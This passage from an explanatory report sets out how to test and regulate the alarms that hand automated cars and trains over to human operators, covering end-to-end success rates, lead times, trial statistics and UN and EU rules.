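These rules cover most of what a good question needs, including a cautious default and a check on the human's decision. They help less in a case like the one in Austin, because the Act is written around manoeuvres and the Waymo car asked about a fact. If a vehicle wrongly accepts that a bus's signals are off, driving past no longer appears to break a rule, so the vehicle has no reason to ask for approval first.

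## Testing whether the alarm works

Both of Tesla's remote-driving collisions in Austin happened after a human had taken control. A designer therefore has to test the whole sequence, from the moment obstacle recognition becomes uncertain until the vehicle has stopped or passed the danger.

### One measure for the whole chain

An alarm succeeds if it sounds, gives the right cause, and leads the operator to the right action in time. The end-to-end success rate is the share of dangerous encounters in which all of this happens. An encounter is dangerous if the vehicle would have hit something if nobody had acted. Annotators should identify these encounters from recordings without using the alarm records, because otherwise the count would leave out encounters the alarm missed.

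In this invented example, each percentage in the second column is a share of the row above:

| | All | Clear daylight | Fog or darkness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous encounters | 200 | 150 | 50 |
| The alarm sounded | 190 (95%) | 148 | 42 |
| It also gave the right cause | 171 (90%) | 142 | 29 |
| The operator also chose the right action | 157 (92%) | 137 | 20 |
| The action also came in time | 146 (93%) | 133 | 13 |
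| Success of the whole chain | 73% | 89% | 26% |

Every step works at least 90% of the time, yet more than one in four encounters ends in failure. The steps also tend to fail together. Fog hides a pedestrian from both the camera and the driver, and a late alarm leaves the driver less time to choose the right action. In the example, fog and darkness account for a quarter of the encounters but 37 of the 54 failures.

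Testing each step separately can hide this. If the company tested its drivers only in clear daylight, the last two steps would succeed 96% and 97% of the time. Multiplying those rates by the 95% and 90% for the first two steps gives 80%, which is higher than the true overall rate and three times the true rate in fog or darkness. Improving one step can also weaken another. A more sensitive monitor catches more dangers but raises more false alarms, which may slow the operator's response.

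Engineers should report the number of false alarms per hour alongside the success rate, because an alarm that sounds constantly never misses an obstacle. They should also report the share of encounters that ended without harm for any reason. This share can't replace the success rate, because a vehicle with good automatic brakes can avoid every collision even if its alarm is useless.

### Measuring lead time

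In a test, somebody usually brakes before the vehicle can hit the obstacle, so engineers have to calculate the lead time. For a stationary obstacle, they divide the distance to it when the alarm starts by the vehicle's speed at that moment.

A missed danger counts as a lead time of zero. Tagiew's measure for trains follows the same principle, treating an obstacle the system never detects like one it detects on contact. Suppose ten encounters have lead times of 12, 11, 10, 10, 9, 9, 8, 7, 3 and 0 seconds. The average is 7.9 seconds, or 8.8 if the engineers leave out the miss. If the operator and the manoeuvre together need six seconds, two of the ten alarms failed, which neither average shows. A better summary is the share of encounters with at least two seconds of lead time, at least four, at least six and so on.

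The time the operator needs to take over varies too. Suppose lead times of 4, 8 and 12 seconds are equally likely, and so are required times of 3, 5 and 9 seconds. On average the alarm comes more than two seconds earlier than necessary, but in three of the nine combinations it comes too late. Engineers should measure both times in the same encounter wherever possible, because the conditions that shorten the lead time often slow the operator as well.

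### From recordings to the road

The cheapest test is replay, in which engineers run stored sensor data through the current software and note when the alarm would have sounded. They can repeat this on the same thousand hours of driving after every software change, which makes replay the best way to count false alarms per hour. Replay could also show how often the label-change rule suggested by the Tempe crash would trigger for harmless objects. But it cannot show how an operator would respond, or what the sensors would have recorded if the alarm had made the vehicle slow down.

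Test recordings should come from different drives than the training images. Braakman and colleagues recorded their 8,835 training images and 600 validation images during their own trial. Their detector still missed some obstacles in the validation images, mainly distant ones, crowds of people and groups of parked vehicles. If both sets contained nearly identical frames from the same drive, the detector's error rate would be higher on other drives.

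Next, engineers inject faults and simulate bad weather, for example by adding fog to a recording, spraying water on a lens, or delaying the data from one sensor. Because they know the true cause, they can check whether the alarm identifies it. They should increase each disturbance gradually to find out whether the alarm responds before the detector starts to fail. If the detector starts missing pedestrians when visibility falls below 120 metres, but the alarm responds only below 80 metres, the system gives no warning of those misses between 120 and 80 metres. Engineers can also test a frozen camera image, because new copies of the same picture can look like fresh data.

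Fault injection covers only the faults that the engineers have thought of, and it doesn't show how often a fault occurs in service. Artificial fog may also affect the sensors differently from real fog. The Dutch team tested how the train responded to perception and positioning faults, but not to infrastructure failures, other train failures or emergencies.

Simulator trials test how people respond to the alarm. Participants should have an absorbing task, such as a film or a game, and a long quiet drive before the first alarm. The alarms should have the lead times and errors found in replay, since a perfect alarm would not show how people respond to the real one. Some drives should include a false alarm, and others a danger without any alarm. Engineers can then measure whether participants look in the right place, choose the right action and complete it in time. However, participants know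 they can't be hurt, and an afternoon in a simulator can't reproduce the experience of months of false alarms.

Supervised field runs test the real sensors, brakes and data link together and reveal problems that nobody thought to simulate. *Automatic Shunting* (2023), by the Dutch rail infrastructure manager ProRail, describes a trial of an automated freight locomotive at up to 30 km/h in which overhanging grass and low sun impaired the sensors. ProRail and its partners excluded statistical proof of obstacle detection from the project's scope.

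Field runs need a rule for counting interventions. Early in the Dutch passenger-train trial, safety drivers had to intervene as the train approached obstacles, because of problems with the collision avoidance system and its integration into the train. The system was still found to have missed no obstacle, but under an end-to-end measure, an intervention would count as a failure unless a calculation showed that the train would have stopped in time by itself. Test staff should also place some obstacles without telling the operator, because an operator who expects an obstacle will respond faster than in normal service.

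Operational logs cover many more hours and include operators who have used the alarm for months. But they have no entry for an alarm that should have sounded and didn't. To find those cases, engineers have to search for collisions, hard braking and sudden steering that no alarm preceded, and check a random sample of uneventful stretches.

The logs must go back far enough to show what triggered an alarm. A proposed amendment to the UN's global rules, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would set the recording of camera images to run from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. If an alarm sounds ten seconds before a collision, those images start three seconds too late. The company should also save the images from the start of every alarm.

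### What 49 runs without a miss can support

The Dutch train completed 49 automated runs with a safety driver on board, and the team reported no missed obstacle. If every run has the same chance p of a miss and the runs are independent, the chance of 49 runs without one is (1 − p)⁴⁹. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/49) ≈ 5.9%

A train that misses an obstacle in one run out of 17 on average (5.9%) would still have a one-in-20 chance of completing all 49 runs without a miss. Dividing three by the number of runs gives nearly the same upper bound on the miss rate, 6.1%.

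The bound depends on what counts as a trial (own calculations):

| Unit | Amount without a reported miss | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 49 | 5.9% of runs |
| Driving time | 9.75 hours | One miss every 3.3 hours |
| Distance | 392 km | One miss every 131 km |
| Tests with a mannequin | 10 | 26% of tests |

The last row is the most informative about detecting people, because a run on an empty track cannot produce a miss. Braakman and colleagues report at least ten mannequin tests, but not the total number of obstacles the train met.

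Even the bound of 5.9% per run is optimistic, because the same train covered the same line in one summer and the runs were not independent. Suppose the train made seven runs on each of seven days, and runs on the same day had a correlation of 0.5. A standard correction divides the 49 runs by 1 + (7 − 1) × 0.5 = 4. This is equivalent to about 12 independent runs and raises the bound to 22%.

The software also changed during the trial. The team did not have a reasonably stable version until the start of the second and final week of testing, and made minor updates after that. If 25 of the runs used the stable version, the bound for that version would be 11%.

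Low speed made the task easier. At 20 km/h the train needs 20 metres to stop and could detect a person 50 metres away, which left a margin of 30 metres, or 5.4 seconds. At ten images a second, the detector could have missed the person in about 50 consecutive images and the train would still have stopped in time. At 34 km/h, the detector could not have missed the person in any image.

The obstacles were also few and familiar. They were mostly buffer stops and other trains, and the software could check the position of a buffer stop against its map. The detector had only four classes (person, train, buffer stop and road vehicle), so the trial provides no evidence about obstacles such as fallen trees or cows. All runs took place in daylight, so the bound does not apply at night either.

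The human steps remain largely untested. A remote driver stopped the train and then drove it on, but the trial report gives neither response times nor the number of successful attempts.

To show with 95% confidence that a system misses fewer than 1% of obstacles, testers need 299 independent encounters without a miss, or 473 with one miss. To show that it misses fewer than 0.1%, they need 2,995 without a miss. If 40 drivers each face one unexpected alarm in a simulator and all respond correctly, then at the same confidence level, as many as 7% of drivers could still fail.

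### Signs of a failing alarm

Rising response times suggest that operators have stopped trusting the alarm or are overloaded. The average may not show this, so the company should also track the slowest responses. If the median stays at three seconds but the slowest 5% of responses go from taking over six seconds to over nine, more operators will run out of time. The company should compare similar alarms in similar conditions, because winter darkness can also slow people down.

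Another sign is an operator who acknowledges an alarm but does not brake, look at the road or open the video. That may be reasonable if the alarm is obviously false, so the company should measure how often operators do this only for alarms that later proved justified.

If most alarms list the same cause, the diagnosis may have stopped working. If that cause is glare, even at night, the software is probably using it as a default. A scratched lens is more likely if the alarms all come from one vehicle. A long spell of fog can also make one cause account for most alarms even when nothing is faulty, so the company should compare the causes with weather records.

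The most serious sign that the alarm isn't working is a collision with no alarm, or with one that came too late for anyone to respond. Companies should investigate each case immediately, because a trend would appear only after more collisions.

A sudden drop in alarms may mean that the monitor has failed, though it can look like an improvement. If a fleet normally has 12 alarms a month and alarms occur independently, the chance of three or fewer in a month is about 0.2%. The vehicle can check for a failed monitor by regularly running it on a stored recording that should trigger the alarm.

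### The evidence regulators ask for

The UN sent countries its new draft rules for automated driving, Regulation 185, on 30 July 2026. The rules will be adopted and take effect six months later, at the end of January 2027, unless more than one fifth of the participating countries object.

The UN rules also cover vehicles that still need a human as a fallback. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a vendor's summary of the parallel global technical regulation, says such a vehicle must check that the person is ready before handing over control, and must bring itself to a safe state if the person does not respond.

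Manufacturers must show that their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. They do this with a safety case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that an authority or assessor reviews (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). According to Gardner's *UN automated driving regulation* (2026), the evidence must combine simulation, controlled tests and real-world data, because no single method is enough. Manufacturers must also monitor their vehicles in service and report safety-related incidents.

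According to the UN session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the rules rely more on this evidence than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. Manufacturers will therefore have to justify many of their own targets, so it is important to choose a measure such as end-to-end success before the tests begin. A guidance document will explain which occurrences manufacturers must report and at what thresholds. UN experts were still revising it as of their September 2026 session, according to GlobalAutoRegs' report. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, the international motoring federation, regards the rules as a beginning and not as final proof that the technology is safe.

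The United States takes part through the global technical regulation. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), participating countries are expected to start adopting some or all of it into national law, but can decline if they give the reason in writing. The EU already has type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles, set out in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). The current consolidated version dates from 24 March 2026.

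Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 comes closer to describing a good alarm. It requires that people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, avoid relying on it too much, and intervene or stop it. But it does not apply directly to AI safety components covered by the EU's laws on vehicle type approval and rail interoperability. Instead, the Commission must take such requirements into account when it writes new technical rules for these components under those laws.

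For cars, the most relevant technical standard is ISO 21448, published in 2022. It covers the safety of the intended functionality, meaning hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. For example, a detector may work as designed but miss a cyclist in glare. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver reading a book when the system requires constant attention. Developers have to reduce the risk from hazardous situations they know about and search for ones they don't. Tests with injected fog help them reduce the known risks, and they can use long field runs and operational logs to search for unknown ones.

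Tagiew explains that European railways have two other routes to approval for these systems. One is to compare the system with a human driver. In the measurements he collected, drivers detected a person in a safety jacket from a median distance of 400 metres by day and less than 60 metres at night. The Dutch camera's consistent range of 50 metres is far below the daytime figure. It might compare well at night, but the trial included no night runs.

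The other route is to calculate the risk. Tagiew gives the limit for accidents with one death as 10⁻⁷ per hour, or one in ten million hours. Proving this by driving alone would take 30 million hours without such an accident, or about 3,400 years for a single train. Developers can instead consider separately how often dangerous encounters happen and how often they end in a death. If a dangerous encounter happens once in 10,000 hours, the train and its operator may fail fatally in at most one encounter in 1,000. About 3,000 staged encounters without a failure would support that figure, provided they are as varied as the real ones.
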